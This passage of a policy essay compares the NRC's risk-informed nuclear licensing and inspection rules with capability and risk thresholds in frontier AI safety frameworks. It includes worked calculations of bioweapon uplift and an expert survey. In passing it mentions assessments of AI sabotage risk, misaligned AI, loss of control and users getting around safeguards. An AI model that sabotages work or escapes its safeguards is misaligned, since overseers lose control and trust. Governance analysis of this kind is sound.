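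### Criticism from both sides

Many in the industry thought that the NRC's caution kept unnecessary rules in place. *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach*, 1999 testimony to Congress by GAO, the congressional audit office, described a plant that had to operate, maintain and periodically replace about 635 valves and 33 pumps according to NRC regulations. A risk study found that some 515 of the valves and 12 of the pumps posed little risk. It also identified 25 high-risk components that the rules treated no differently from the rest. The rules therefore required unnecessary work on most of the valves and may have led the company to give too little attention to more important parts. EPRI argued that conservative requirements had been justified when engineers lacked experience with nuclear power, and it advocated risk-informed decisions.

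George Apostolakis, a member of the advisory committee who later became an NRC commissioner, wanted to limit defense in depth. At the meeting in 2000, he argued that the pioneers had needed it because they could not quantify their uncertainties. Engineers could now quantify many of them, so he would keep defense in depth only for the uncertainties they still could not quantify. The committee's chairman, Dana Powers, saw a possible paradox, because engineers would be using an analysis to decide where they needed protection against errors in that same analysis. *A Proposed Risk Management Regulatory Framework* (Apostolakis, Lui et al., 2012) concluded that defense in depth had served the NRC well, but that the agency applied it inconsistently and had no guidance on how much was enough.

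The NRC replied to the complaint about needless rules by saying that PRA could help remove them, but only through a formal change, and that companies had to obey each rule until then. GAO's testimony supports some of this caution. In 1999 neither the NRC nor the industry had a standard for the quality of a risk assessment. Inspections of 26 plants had also confirmed that some companies did not keep accurate records of their plants' designs, so risk calculations based on those records may not match the plants as they actually ran.

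Other critics feared that risk assessment would become a way to relax the rules. Murley supported risk-informed regulation but warned in 2000 against letting it become a code word for deregulation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* called on Congress to give the NRC enough money to restore safety margins. The group complained that the assessments assumed far fewer mistakes by plant workers than experience showed. Underestimating these mistakes makes a plant look safer than it is, which makes it easier to argue that a backup or an inspection is unnecessary.

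When a commenter raised the same fear in 1995, the NRC answered that it did not intend to replace defense in depth with PRA, and that risk findings should also support new requirements where appropriate. This is fair as a statement of policy, but it is harder to use risk findings to add requirements than to remove them. A new requirement that goes beyond adequate protection has to pass the Backfit Rule's tests of benefit and cost, while companies have a financial incentive to look for requirements they can drop.

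NRC staff added to this imbalance in December 1998, when they recommended making risk-informed rules voluntary. They thought it would be very difficult to show that compulsory rules would make the public safer, and they worried that such rules would imply current plants were less safe. A company could then adopt the new approach if it expected to save money and keep the old rules otherwise. According to GAO, the commissioners were concerned that this would create two classes of plants under two sets of regulations.

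## How a risk-informed decision is made, step by step

A reactor's licensing basis is the set of rules, technical limits and commitments that its owner must follow. Companies often ask the NRC to change part of it, for example so they can test a valve less often or take longer over repairs. Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), sets out the procedure for using risk estimates in such requests. The NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, dates the first version to July 1998 and the current third revision to January 2018.

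Companies don't have to use this procedure to justify a change. NRC staff generally decide a request on traditional engineering alone if it stays within positions they have already approved. If a request goes further, risk estimates matter more, and the company has to show that its methods and data are good enough for the decision.

The NRC chose to allow only small increases in risk, although it could have allowed any increase that still left the public adequately protected. It did so because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry. How to treat the very smallest increases was a policy question, and a staff paper from the NRC (1997) listed it among three issues to resolve before the guide was final.

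### The five principles

Under the guide, a change should satisfy five principles:

1. It meets current regulations, unless the company is openly asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defense in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and fits the NRC's safety goals.
5. The company monitors the effects afterwards.

Only the fourth principle has numbers attached. The first three depend on an existing body of safety requirements, which frontier AI may not have.

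For defense in depth, the guide distinguishes four layers: a sturdy plant where accidents rarely start, systems that prevent core damage when they do, the containment, and measures such as evacuation. The company has to consider whether the change would upset the balance among these layers or weaken the physical barriers around the fuel. It also examines redundancy, protection against failures with a shared cause, and the scope for human error. It considers, too, whether the change would replace equipment with what the NRC calls programmatic activities, such as extra inspections or training. The plant must still meet the intent of its original design criteria.

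A company can use its risk assessment to support these arguments, but it can't justify the balance among layers with the assessment alone, because the layers also have to cover failures that the assessment missed. The principle still allows a company to weaken one protection against shared failures if it adds another that makes up for it.

The test for safety margins is more conventional. The plant must still meet the engineering codes the NRC has approved and the limits in its own safety analysis. If the company wants to revise one of those limits, the new limit must leave enough room for uncertainty in the analysis and data.

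The company monitors equipment after the change to check whether it performs as well as the analysis assumed. The staff worry most about changes that affect a large class of components, since many of them could then deteriorate for the same reason. When the uncertainty is high, the staff expect the company to introduce the change in stages. The company keeps the monitoring results at the plant for inspectors and does not have to send them to the NRC.

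### The numeric regions

The guide sorts requests by how much they would increase core damage frequency (CDF) and large early release frequency (LERF). All figures in the table are accidents per million reactor-years. The ceilings on total risk, 100 for CDF and 10 for LERF, are the figures the NRC had already tied to its health objectives.

| Increase in CDF | Increase in LERF | How the NRC treats the request |
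|---|---|---|
| Very small: below 1 | Below 0.1 | Staff consider it without requiring a figure for the plant's total risk. If there are signs that the total is well above the ceiling, the company should look for ways to reduce it. |
| Small: 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Staff consider it only if the company can reasonably show that the plant's total is below the ceiling. |
| Larger: above 10 | Above 1 | Staff would not normally consider it. |

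A request has to pass on both measures. One that clearly lowers CDF and LERF satisfies the fourth principle without further calculation.

These regions limit increases in risk more tightly than total risk. Suppose one plant has a CDF of 5 in a million per year and wants to add 12 in a million, while another has a CDF of 90 in a million and wants to add 5. The NRC would normally reject the first request, though the plant's total would be only 17 in a million, and could approve the second, which would bring the total to 95. This makes more sense as a way to stop companies from using up safety they already have than as a way to hold every plant to the same level of risk, and the NRC does want reactors to operate at "a prudent margin above adequate protection."

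A company might also try to split one large change into many small ones. Twenty changes that each add 0.9 in a million to the risk would add 18 in a million altogether, although each is very small. The guide therefore tells companies to track the cumulative effect and include past changes in the risk assessment, but it sets no numeric cap on the total.

Companies may also combine several changes in one request, so that an improvement in one place offsets an added risk elsewhere. The NRC restricts these trades. A company should not accept more risk from a fairly common event, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in return for less risk from a rare one, such as an earthquake. The two changes may cancel out in the total, but the estimate of earthquake risk is usually much less certain.

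### Uncertainty and results near a boundary

The guide separates three kinds of uncertainty. The easiest to handle is uncertainty about inputs, such as how often a pump fails. Analysts give each input a range of values, and a computer combines the ranges into a range for the result. The company then compares the mean of that range with the guidelines. If an increase in risk is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9 in a million, the mean is 4 in a million, twice the middle value. Using the mean gives some weight to the possibility that the risk is much higher than the middle value.

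Uncertainty about the model is harder to average. Experts may disagree about how to model a crew's behavior in an emergency, and any weights analysts give the competing models are subjective. Here the guide calls for sensitivity studies, in which analysts repeat the calculation with other reasonable assumptions. An assumption counts as reasonable if specialists broadly accept it and it has at least as sound a basis as the one it replaces. The result should generally stay in the same region. If it doesn't, the company can use the study to decide where it needs extra precautions or closer monitoring.

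The last kind of uncertainty, completeness, concerns what the assessment leaves out. A company can extend the assessment, apply stricter guidelines to itself, or argue that the missing parts would not affect the decision. It can also design the change to avoid the gap. For example, if its assessment doesn't cover accidents during shutdown, it can ask for a change that applies only while the reactor is at power. None of these options helps with the influence of management, which analysts still could not assess explicitly in 2018.

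Because of these uncertainties, the NRC drew blurry lines between the regions and calls the figures "indicative." It reviews an application more closely when the result is nearer a boundary. A company whose result falls slightly on the wrong side can argue that its analysis was too cautious or that the change has benefits the numbers don't include. It should also look for unmeasured harms, such as extra work for the operators. Its application should explain which accidents contribute most to the result and how realistically the company modeled them. NRC staff also want to know about past changes and inspection findings at the plant, the benefit of the proposed change, and whether a version with less added risk would be practical.

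The guidelines are firm in one situation. Some companies have permission to approve certain changes themselves, and in those programs a change fails if its result is above the guidelines. The company can still bring the change to the NRC, which alone has the discretion to excuse the excess and may weigh other evidence.

This matters more as the NRC lets companies make more decisions. Section 50.59 of its regulations, which is separate from the guide, covers changes that a company may make without asking the NRC first. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) endorsed an industry method for evaluating these changes by their risk, as an alternative to the section's usual criteria. A rule it proposed the next month, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let companies use numerical risk results to show that a change does not cause a "more than minimal increase" under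 section 50.59. In those cases, no NRC reviewer would weigh the number against other considerations before the change took effect.

### One plant and three requests

Consider an invented plant with two emergency generators and a total CDF of 4 in 100,000 per year, or 40 in a million. Its license allows it to run for a few days with one generator out of service. The company wants more time for repairs and expects to have one generator out for ten extra days a year. During those days, according to its risk assessment, CDF is higher than normal by 110 in a million per year. Averaged over the year, the change adds

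110 × 10/365 = 3 in a million per year.

This is a small increase, and the new total of 43 is well below the ceiling of 100. If one core-damage accident in 20 leads to a large early release, LERF rises by 0.15, to about 2.2 in a million, which also passes.

Staff then check the request against the other principles. The change breaks no regulation and alters no design limits. The second generator stays available, and the guide allows a temporary loss of redundancy if the company can justify it. When analysts assume the crew takes longer to restore outside power, the added risk doubles to 6 in a million but stays in the same region. The company agrees to record how long each generator is out of service. Staff could reasonably approve this request.

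Suppose instead that the company wants to retire a steam-driven cooling pump, which would also add 3 in a million. All the plant's other pumps need electricity, so this is the only one that would work if outside power and both generators failed. The CDF and LERF results are the same as before, but staff would refuse the request because nothing else provides this defense. The calculated increase is small because the assessment treats a failure of both generators as very unlikely. If the analysts have underestimated the chance that a shared cause, such as bad fuel, disables both, retiring the pump would add much more risk than they calculated. Staff might approve the request if the company offered to install a pump with its own diesel engine.

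Finally, suppose the company returns to its generators and asks for 40 extra days a year instead of ten. The increase would be 12 in a million, and staff would not normally consider the request, even though the plant's total would be only 52 in a million. Asking for 33 days would bring the increase down to 9.9 in a million, just inside the middle region, but nobody can know the risk that precisely. The company could also look for cautious assumptions to remove from its calculation. Guidelines therefore create some of the same temptation as binding limits, but a reviewer who distrusts the recalculation can refuse the request even if the new figure is low enough.

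The company's records matter here too. If the NRC approved ten extra days and the generators are actually out for 40, the plant is running with an increase in risk that the NRC would normally have rejected.

### Sorting equipment by its importance

The NRC also uses risk estimates to decide how much attention a piece of equipment deserves. Its older rules divide equipment into safety-related items, which the plant relies on in design-basis accidents, and everything else. Safety-related items are subject to "special treatment," which the NRC (2004) described as requirements that provide more assurance than normal industrial practice. These requirements include quality records, testing and proof that a part can survive an earthquake.

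These requirements can make even an unimportant part expensive to replace. The South Texas Project, a nuclear plant, had permission to apply lighter quality assurance to parts with little effect on safety. But according to the NRC, other special requirements still applied when it bought replacements, so the plant didn't get the full savings. In July 1999 its operator asked for an exemption from many of those requirements.

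Since 2004, section 50.69 of the regulations has let any company with a conventional water-cooled reactor apply for similar treatment. The section, eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, creates four classes:

| | Important to safety in practice | Of low importance |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-related** | Class 1: special treatment continues. | Class 3: the company may drop many special requirements. |
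| **Not safety-related** | Class 2: the company must make sure the equipment performs as well as the risk assessment assumes. | Class 4: the company may drop any of the listed requirements that applied. |

To place equipment in these classes, analysts often calculate how much the plant's risk depends on each item. One measure, risk achievement worth, is the plant's CDF assuming the item is out of action, divided by the plant's normal CDF. For a generator at the invented plant, that is 150 divided by 40, or 3.75. A valve whose failure barely changed the CDF would have a value close to 1.

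The NRC warns that such rankings apply to single items, not combinations. A hundred valves might each score close to 1, yet relaxing maintenance on all of them could cause several to fail together. Section 50.69 therefore requires an evaluation showing that any increase in CDF and LERF from the relaxed treatment would be small, taking shared causes of failure into account. A company must also classify whole systems, so it can't select only the parts that are expensive to maintain.

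A panel with expertise in risk assessment, safety analysis, operations and engineering has to decide the classification, which doesn't follow automatically from the scores. The panel must consider accidents and operating conditions that the PRA doesn't model. The process must also preserve defense in depth and, for Class 3, safety margins. Under the cautious default that the NRC guide describes for applications of this kind, equipment generally counts as important unless there is compelling evidence that it isn't.

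Class 3 equipment must still work in a design-basis accident. The company must inspect and test it, fix faults promptly, and reconsider the classification if the equipment fails more often than the analysis assumed. The company must review the whole scheme at least once every two refueling outages.

Class 2 could include high-risk components that the old rules did not cover, such as the 25 in GAO's example, but only at plants whose owners choose to adopt section 50.69.

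### Grading inspection findings by color

When NRC inspectors find that a company has fallen short of a requirement or standard, they estimate how much the lapse increased the plant's risk and give the finding a color. Each threshold in the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) is ten times the one below it, as with the regions for license changes. A finding is green if the lapse increased CDF by up to 1 in a million per year, white if by up to 10 in a million, yellow if by up to 100 in a million, and red if by more than that. The LERF thresholds are a tenth of these.

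Suppose a badly written maintenance procedure at the invented plant leaves one generator unable to start. The added risk is 0.9 in a million if this lasts three days (a green finding), 9 in a million after 30 days (white), 12 in a million after 40 days (yellow), and 110 in a million after a full year (red). The finding concerns the bad procedure, not the broken generator, because it is meant to judge the company's performance. An increase of 3 in a million can therefore be acceptable if the company has analyzed it and obtained approval, but earn a white finding if it results from neglect.

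The color helps determine how closely the NRC supervises the plant. A green finding doesn't excuse the company from obeying the rule it broke. If a finding may be worse than green, a panel of NRC staff reviews it, and the company can respond in writing or at a public conference before the final decision. The whole process should take no more than 255 days.

Officials rely on the number more here than in a license change. They have a separate, qualitative method for findings that are hard to quantify, but the NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* tells them not to switch to it just because a result seems too high or too low. Instead, they should use the appropriate method to determine the color and seek an exception to the supervision that would normally follow. They can rely on the number more partly because a mistake leads to too much or too little supervision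 rather than directly to a license.

Recent changes have also reduced the role of judgment at the bottom of the scale. Inspectors first decide whether a lapse is minor, in which case it gets no color. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes new screening questions and numeric thresholds that took effect in May 2026. For example, if equipment that protects against floods is degraded for more than one day but less than 14, the finding is green. To depart from the screening outcome, staff must take the case to a review board and get a director's approval.

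These criteria should make inspectors more consistent, but they apply only to problems that inspectors find. In March 2026 the commissioners voted for a leaner inspection program. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, that vote and related changes, some of them still proposals, would reduce baseline inspection hours by 38 percent.

### No formula for weighing the evidence

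For license changes, the guide specifies what reviewers must consider but not how much weight to give each consideration. The NRC says that no single analysis is sufficient and that staff rely on their independent judgment of the whole application. They must document the evidence but don't have to combine it formally. The guide describes comparing risk results with the guidelines as "somewhat subjective."

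This causes little trouble when a request plainly fails one of the principles, like the plan to retire the steam-driven pump. But suppose the company offers to make up for the longer generator repairs by keeping a portable generator on site, which the crew would have to connect within an hour. One reviewer might consider this a sensible precaution, while another might object that it relies too heavily on people doing the right thing under stress. The guide warns against "overreliance" on such measures but gives no way to measure it. Under the guide, the layers of defense are in reasonable balance as long as each one still provides an acceptable level of protection, but the reviewer has to decide what is acceptable.

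A formula would have to convert defense in depth into an equivalent amount of core damage risk. The NRC could, for instance, count the loss of an independent backup as an extra 20 in a million chance of core damage per year. Reviewers would then agree more often, but a company with a low enough risk estimate could go without the backup. The backup is there largely because the estimate might be wrong, so the NRC has a good reason not to assign it a fixed value.

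The drawback of that choice is that outsiders can check whether reviewers considered everything, but not whether they gave each point the right weight. The same evidence could support either approval or refusal, and a company that loses money every day its reactor is shut down will press for approval. NRC staff had this discretion in weighing evidence in 2001, when they let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection that would have revealed a deep cavity in the lid of its reactor vessel.

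## Capability thresholds and risk thresholds for frontier AI

A company that asks the NRC to change its license often submits a risk estimate, and the reviewer decides how much weight to give it. AI companies rarely have such an estimate when they want to release a new model. Instead, they test what the model can do and compare the results with capability thresholds. Both positions described here accept this practice for now, but they disagree about whether someone should also state how much risk the thresholds are meant to allow.

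### Testing capabilities and leaving risk for later

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues for relying on capabilities. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It considers compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, easy to measure but a poor guide to risk, because a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. It therefore thinks developers should use compute only to choose models for closer study.

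The Forum accepts that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm but objects that nobody can yet apply them well. Aviation regulators have long accident records and understand how airplanes fail. AI developers have little data on past incidents, their models may fail in new ways, and the harm depends on how people and institutions react. Koessler and colleagues add that the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on terrorists and on society's weak points.

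Capabilities are easier to test than risks. A developer can ask a model to correct a faulty laboratory protocol, or compare how well novices do a task with and without the model's help. The Forum calls capability thresholds "an effective compromise" between compute and risk, but concedes that they may not account for how people use a model after release. A model is less dangerous when only fifty vetted laboratories can use it than when it is on a public website, even though its capabilities are the same.

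Some participants in the AI Action Summit workshop took a similar view when they warned against copying nuclear power and aviation. According to the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD AI Unit, participants thought a threshold is useful when someone can assess a model against it, and both governments and developers can run capability tests. Participants also worried that a precise probability can hide the value judgments behind it. Several found it hard to translate between risk and capability, which makes it hard to derive one kind of threshold from the other.

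The Forum remains open to using risk thresholds later, and expects them to offer a more direct basis for decisions if robust methods for estimating risk emerge.

### The two-tier scheme

Koessler and colleagues agree that capability tests should govern most decisions, but they want the tests to be based on a stated risk threshold. Under their scheme, a regulator, or a company if no regulator has acted, first sets a limit on acceptable risk. Analysts then build risk models, which trace the paths from an AI model's capabilities to harm, much as event trees trace the paths to core damage. They use the risk models to look for the capability level at which risk would exceed the limit, given a particular set of safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests each new AI model against it.

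One reason for the extra tier is to keep thresholds consistent across different dangers. Suppose a developer sets its thresholds for hacking and biological weapons separately, by asking experts what sounds alarming. The hacking threshold might allow a 1 in 1,000 chance of a thousand deaths and the biological weapons threshold only 1 in 100,000, without anyone noticing. The developer could then spend most of its safety budget on the smaller danger. Koessler and colleagues also found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause great harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, because other barriers may prevent the harm.

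Koessler and colleagues cite the NRC's safety goals, which shape the agency's rules, as a precedent. The risk threshold would similarly shape the capability threshold, which would govern the models.

A company might keep a capability threshold that seems to allow too much risk, either because the capability is very beneficial or because the company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues also want expert judgment and principles of safe design, such as redundancy and defense in depth, to influence the choice of thresholds.

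Koessler and colleagues would also let companies compare a model's estimated risk with the risk threshold, in case a capability threshold is badly placed or out of date. An estimate above the risk threshold might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests with outside evaluators. This comparison would count for more as the estimates improve. They do not specify how good the estimates would have to be, so a company that dislikes the result can always say that the estimates are not good enough yet.

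Risk estimates that are too poor to decide a release may still be good enough to set a capability threshold, partly because of timing. Analysts can set a threshold over months, before anyone knows which model will cross it, whereas a release decision comes when the product is finished and customers are waiting. Koessler and colleagues think there is still an incentive to underestimate risk when setting a threshold, but a weaker one. How much the poor estimates matter also depends on the calculation itself.

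### Converting a risk limit into a capability limit

Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a mass-casualty biological attack. Analysts expect 20 attempts a year by groups that use the model, and they think each attempt would succeed once in 100,000 times without it. All these numbers are invented. The permitted rise in the success rate of each attempt is

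0.0001 ÷ 20 = 0.000005, or 5 in a million.

The unaided rate is 10 in a million, so the aided rate may be at most 15 in a million, or 1.5 times the unaided rate. A model that raises the rate above this limit crosses the capability threshold.

Now suppose the developer adds safeguards that stop 90 percent of the aided attempts from getting any help, and those groups carry on without it. Only two attempts a year still benefit from the model, so each may gain 50 in a million. This raises the permitted rate to 60 in a million, six times the unaided rate. A capability threshold therefore means little unless the developer specifies the safeguards that go with it.

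The number of attempts is the figure analysts are least likely to know. The table shows the highest success rate the same limit would permit, as a multiple of the unaided rate.

| AI-aided attempts per year | Without safeguards | With safeguards that stop 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 times | 51 times |
| 20 | 1.5 times | 6 times |
| 200 | 1.05 times | 1.5 times |

The risk threshold would allow a model without safeguards to multiply an attacker's chances of success by six if there are two attempts a year, but to raise them by only 5 percent if there are 200. An intelligence service might not know which number of attempts is right, and an AI company knows even less. This supports the Forum's view that the risk side of the calculation isn't ready.

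But a developer that skips the calculation still faces the same uncertainty. If it allows a model to double an attacker's chances of success, it accepts an added risk of 1 in 50,000 a year with two attempts a year, or 1 in 500 with 200. The calculation at least shows what the developer would need to find out. It also shows that safeguards that stop nine in ten attempts reduce the risk as much as a tenfold fall in the number of attempts.

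The multiple also depends on the starting point. If one in a million unaided attempts succeeds, the same rise of 5 in a million multiplies the success rate by 6 instead of 1.5. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want limits on added risk to use absolute figures. They note that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks.

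Turning the permitted success rate into a test is also difficult. Nobody can watch a million attempts, so developers can only test parts of the task. Koessler and colleagues mention dividing a biological attack into five steps: having the idea, acquiring the material, multiplying it, preparing it for use and releasing it. Suppose an unaided group has a one in ten chance at each step, which gives 1 in 100,000 overall. If the model helps with only one step, it reaches the 1.5-fold limit when success at that step rises from 10 to 15 percent, and the sixfold limit at 60 percent. An experiment with about a dozen volunteers in each group would probably detect a jump to 60 percent, but reliably detecting a rise to 15 percent would require about 700 in each group. If the model instead raises success at all five steps from 10 to 11 percent, the overall rate rises by 61 percent and exceeds the 1.5-fold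 limit, although hardly any experiment would detect the change at a single step.

A strict risk limit can produce a capability threshold too low for tests to detect, even when everyone agrees on the inputs. The developer would then have to hold the model back or rely on better safeguards, which raise the permitted capability to a level that tests can detect.

The regulator also has to decide which risks the 1 in 10,000 limit covers. A limit on biological attacks alone should be stricter than one that also includes cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, because it covers only part of the total risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, US launch regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The limit also needs a time period. A limit on harm within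 12 months of a release would fit the business year, but it would miss a weapons project that takes three years.

### What experts thought in 2024

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, surveyed experts on many of these questions. They invited 379 people in September and October 2024, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. The participants came from universities, governments, companies and civil society. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any question.

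| Statement (shortened) | Average score |
|---|---|
| If a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before release. | 1.49 |
| A lack of reliable methods makes it hard to set and evaluate risk thresholds. | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release. | 1.22 |
| The limits of model evaluations make it hard to set and evaluate capability thresholds. | 1.21 |
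| Risk thresholds should be used to set capability thresholds. | 0.56 |
| Because risk estimates are unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold should not trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on release. | 0.00 |

The experts' answers only moderately support the two-tier scheme. They liked using risk thresholds directly, as one input to a release decision, much more than using them to set capability thresholds, which Koessler and colleagues consider the main use of risk thresholds.

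The answers also raise a problem for relying on capability thresholds alone, which assumes that developers can test capabilities much better than they can estimate risks. The experts agreed almost equally strongly that poor methods hinder each kind of threshold. But the scores measure agreement that a problem exists, not how large it is, so capability tests could still be far more reliable than risk estimates.

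The average response to the statement about a strict rule was exactly zero. This is hard to interpret because the statement combined a reason with a conclusion. Someone who wanted a strict rule despite poor estimates would disagree with it, and so might someone who opposed strict rules for another reason.

Private-sector respondents agreed less than everyone else that capability thresholds should rest on risk thresholds (an average of −0.08 against 0.70). They were also less worried about the limits of model evaluations (0.67 against 1.46). Company staff may know more about the tests, but they also work for the organizations that a stated risk limit would constrain. The private-sector group was small, about a fifth of the respondents who gave their sector.

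The experts had much clearer views on who should set and verify thresholds. Of all the statements, they most supported the one that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and least supported the one that AI companies alone should set them (−1.43). They also strongly agreed that companies may play down risks to stay below a risk threshold (1.44).

Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive. They did not ask respondents whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have implied that they were. Schuett also helped devise the two-tier scheme. The answers date from late 2024, and AI has progressed rapidly in the two years since.

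### The numbers missing from current frameworks

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy that describes how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve of them for SaferAI, an organization that wants AI companies to adopt the risk management practices of older industries. None of the twelve frameworks stated an acceptable risk as a probability and a severity.

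OpenAI and xAI quantified severe harm but did not say what probability of it they would accept. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than one hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase, and it set no criteria for accepting the risk that a model pursues goals of its own. Meta listed the catastrophes it wanted to prevent and hoped that publishing its approach would encourage research on quantifying risk.

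Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the first version defined the safeguards needed at each level of capability to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place. The new version separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

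The main provisions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still specify no acceptable probability of harm. They recommend that once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should present a strong argument about the risk. The argument should show that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. This standard limits added risk, but it uses the word "significantly" rather than a number.

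Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each danger, the report must analyze the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. On a company page, Anthropic says these reports "quantify risk" across its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). An estimate of the remaining risk is useful, but without a limit set in advance, the company decides whether that risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate.

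The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, doesn't supply the number either. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code tells signatories to write and justify their own criteria for accepting a risk. These are normally tiers based on capabilities, to which a company may add risk estimates. A signatory could therefore adopt the two-tier scheme, but it can also comply without stating a probability.

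Capability thresholds are also vaguely worded. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, by the industry group Frontier Model Forum, compared six developers' thresholds for biological weapons as of May 2025. All six were roughly based on whether a model gives non-experts "significant," "meaningful" or "material" help. The Forum acknowledged that no one had defined these words, so each developer had to use its own judgment.

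The developers also used different baselines to measure how much their models help. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever else was publicly available. Comparing each model with current tools can hide a growing danger. Under the earlier hypothetical limit of 5 in a million per attempt, ten developers could release models one after another, each raising the success rate by 5 in a million over what was already on the market. Every developer would stay within the limit, but together they would raise the rate from 10 to 60 in a million. With 20 attempts a year, the added yearly risk would be 1 in 1,000, ten times what the regulator meant to allow. Using a fixed year as the baseline prevents this, though the Forum thinks it may become too rigid as the world changes.

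### Checking a threshold that has no number behind it

Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer without a stated risk limit sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and that an implicit limit is hard for outsiders to examine. Some critics say that nobody can check such a limit at all.

A capability threshold can be precise without including a probability. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, is an improvement as large as that from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. An auditor with access to the relevant company could investigate whether either threshold had been met.

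Applying such thresholds still takes judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." It published a separate report on sabotage risk to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

Outsiders can also examine the argument for a risk level that a company expresses only in words. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and METR expected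 Anthropic to change the public version as a result. METR could reach this conclusion without knowing what probability "very low" stood for.

Checking whether a threshold is in the right place is much harder. In the invented example, a developer could call help "significant" whether it multiplies an attacker's chances by 1.5, 6 or 51, and only the risk limit shows which of these is too much. Verbal ratings have the same problem. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Without figures, a reader can't tell whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold, or how much further it could rise before the company would stop.

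Changes to a capability threshold are also hard to assess without a stated risk limit. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new wording matched the danger more closely. That may be right, but if the company had stated a risk limit, critics could have asked whether the new wording permitted more risk than the old.

A published limit would not settle such questions while estimates of the number of attackers differ by a factor of 100. The limit would be more useful if the developer also published the assumptions behind its capability threshold, because people can test some of them now. Suppose a developer allows a sixfold increase because it believes its safeguards stop 90 percent of aided attempts. If outside testers find that the safeguards stop only half, ten attempts a year benefit instead of two, and the added risk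 is five times the limit. The testers can show this without knowing anything about terrorists, because they use the developer's own limit and number of attempts. Stelling and colleagues found no framework that set a measurable standard for safeguards of this kind, such as a maximum rate at which users get around them.

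## Whether risk estimates are good enough to decide on

Suppose the imaginary country's limit is 1 core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, and an analyst's middle estimate for a new reactor is 1 in 100,000. The reactor seems ten times safer than the law requires, but whether it passes depends on how unsure the analyst is.

Analysts often describe this uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the true value is as likely to be more than ten times above the median, or middle estimate, as more than ten times below it. The possible high values pull up the mean, which NRC staff compare with their guidelines. The table shows three estimates with the same median. The analyst is 95 percent sure that the true value lies below the 95th percentile.

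| 95th percentile | Mean, per 100,000 reactor-years | Chance that the true value exceeds the limit | Result if the mean counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the median | 2.7 | 5 percent | Passes |
| 30 times the median | 8.5 | 13 percent | Barely passes |
| 100 times the median | 50 | 21 percent | Fails |

The mean reaches the limit when the 95th percentile is about 34 times the median. The license would therefore depend on whether this factor is 30 or 40, which neither side could prove. When the median is closer to the limit, a smaller factor is enough to exceed it. If the company with one generator meant its 9 in 100,000 as a median, the plant would fail with a 95th percentile slightly more than twice as high.

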